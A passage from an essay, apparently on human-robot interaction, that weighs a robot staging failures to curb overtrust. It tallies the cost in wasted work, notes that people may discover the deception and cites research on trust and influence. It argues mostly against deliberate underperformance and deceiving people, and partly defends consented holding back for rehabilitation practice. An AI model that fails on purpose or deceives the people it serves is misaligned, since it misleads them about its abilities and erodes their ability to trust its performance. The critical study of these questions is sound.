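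The objection that people ignore warnings is stronger, but it applies mainly to general warnings repeated over a long time. As described earlier, people took preventive action when a robot's gestures reliably predicted poor performance. A light that comes on only before the robot reaches for a glass is more like those gestures than like a general warning in a car manual.

Staged failures also mislead people about bottles, which the robot handles well. Someone who has seen it drop three will probably start carrying the bottles themselves. Suppose the deception prevents one broken glass, but the person then carries 50 bottles that the robot would have moved safely. At 0.3 points per bottle, the needless work lowers the score by 15 points, almost twice the 7.8 saved by keeping the robot away from the glass. The plan looked worthwhile because the task ended after five objects.

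Over a longer period, people may also find out that a robot is failing on purpose. Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect a robot to deceive them, but this tactic gradually makes that assumption false. In the driving simulation described earlier, apologies after a robot's lie didn't fully restore trust. The tactic may stop working even if people never discover it. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports user studies suggesting that existing methods of influence work for a few interactions and then fail as people adapt.

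The best remaining defense of robots that fail or hold back on purpose is consent in advance. Student pilots accept that an instructor may simulate an engine failure because it keeps them prepared. Someone recovering from a stroke could likewise agree that a robot will sometimes hold back, without saying when, so that they get more exercise. This seems defensible when the aim is practice or attention. It works poorly when the aim is to lower trust in a robot's ability, because a person who knows that some failures are staged can't tell whether the robot dropped a bottle by mistake or on purpose.
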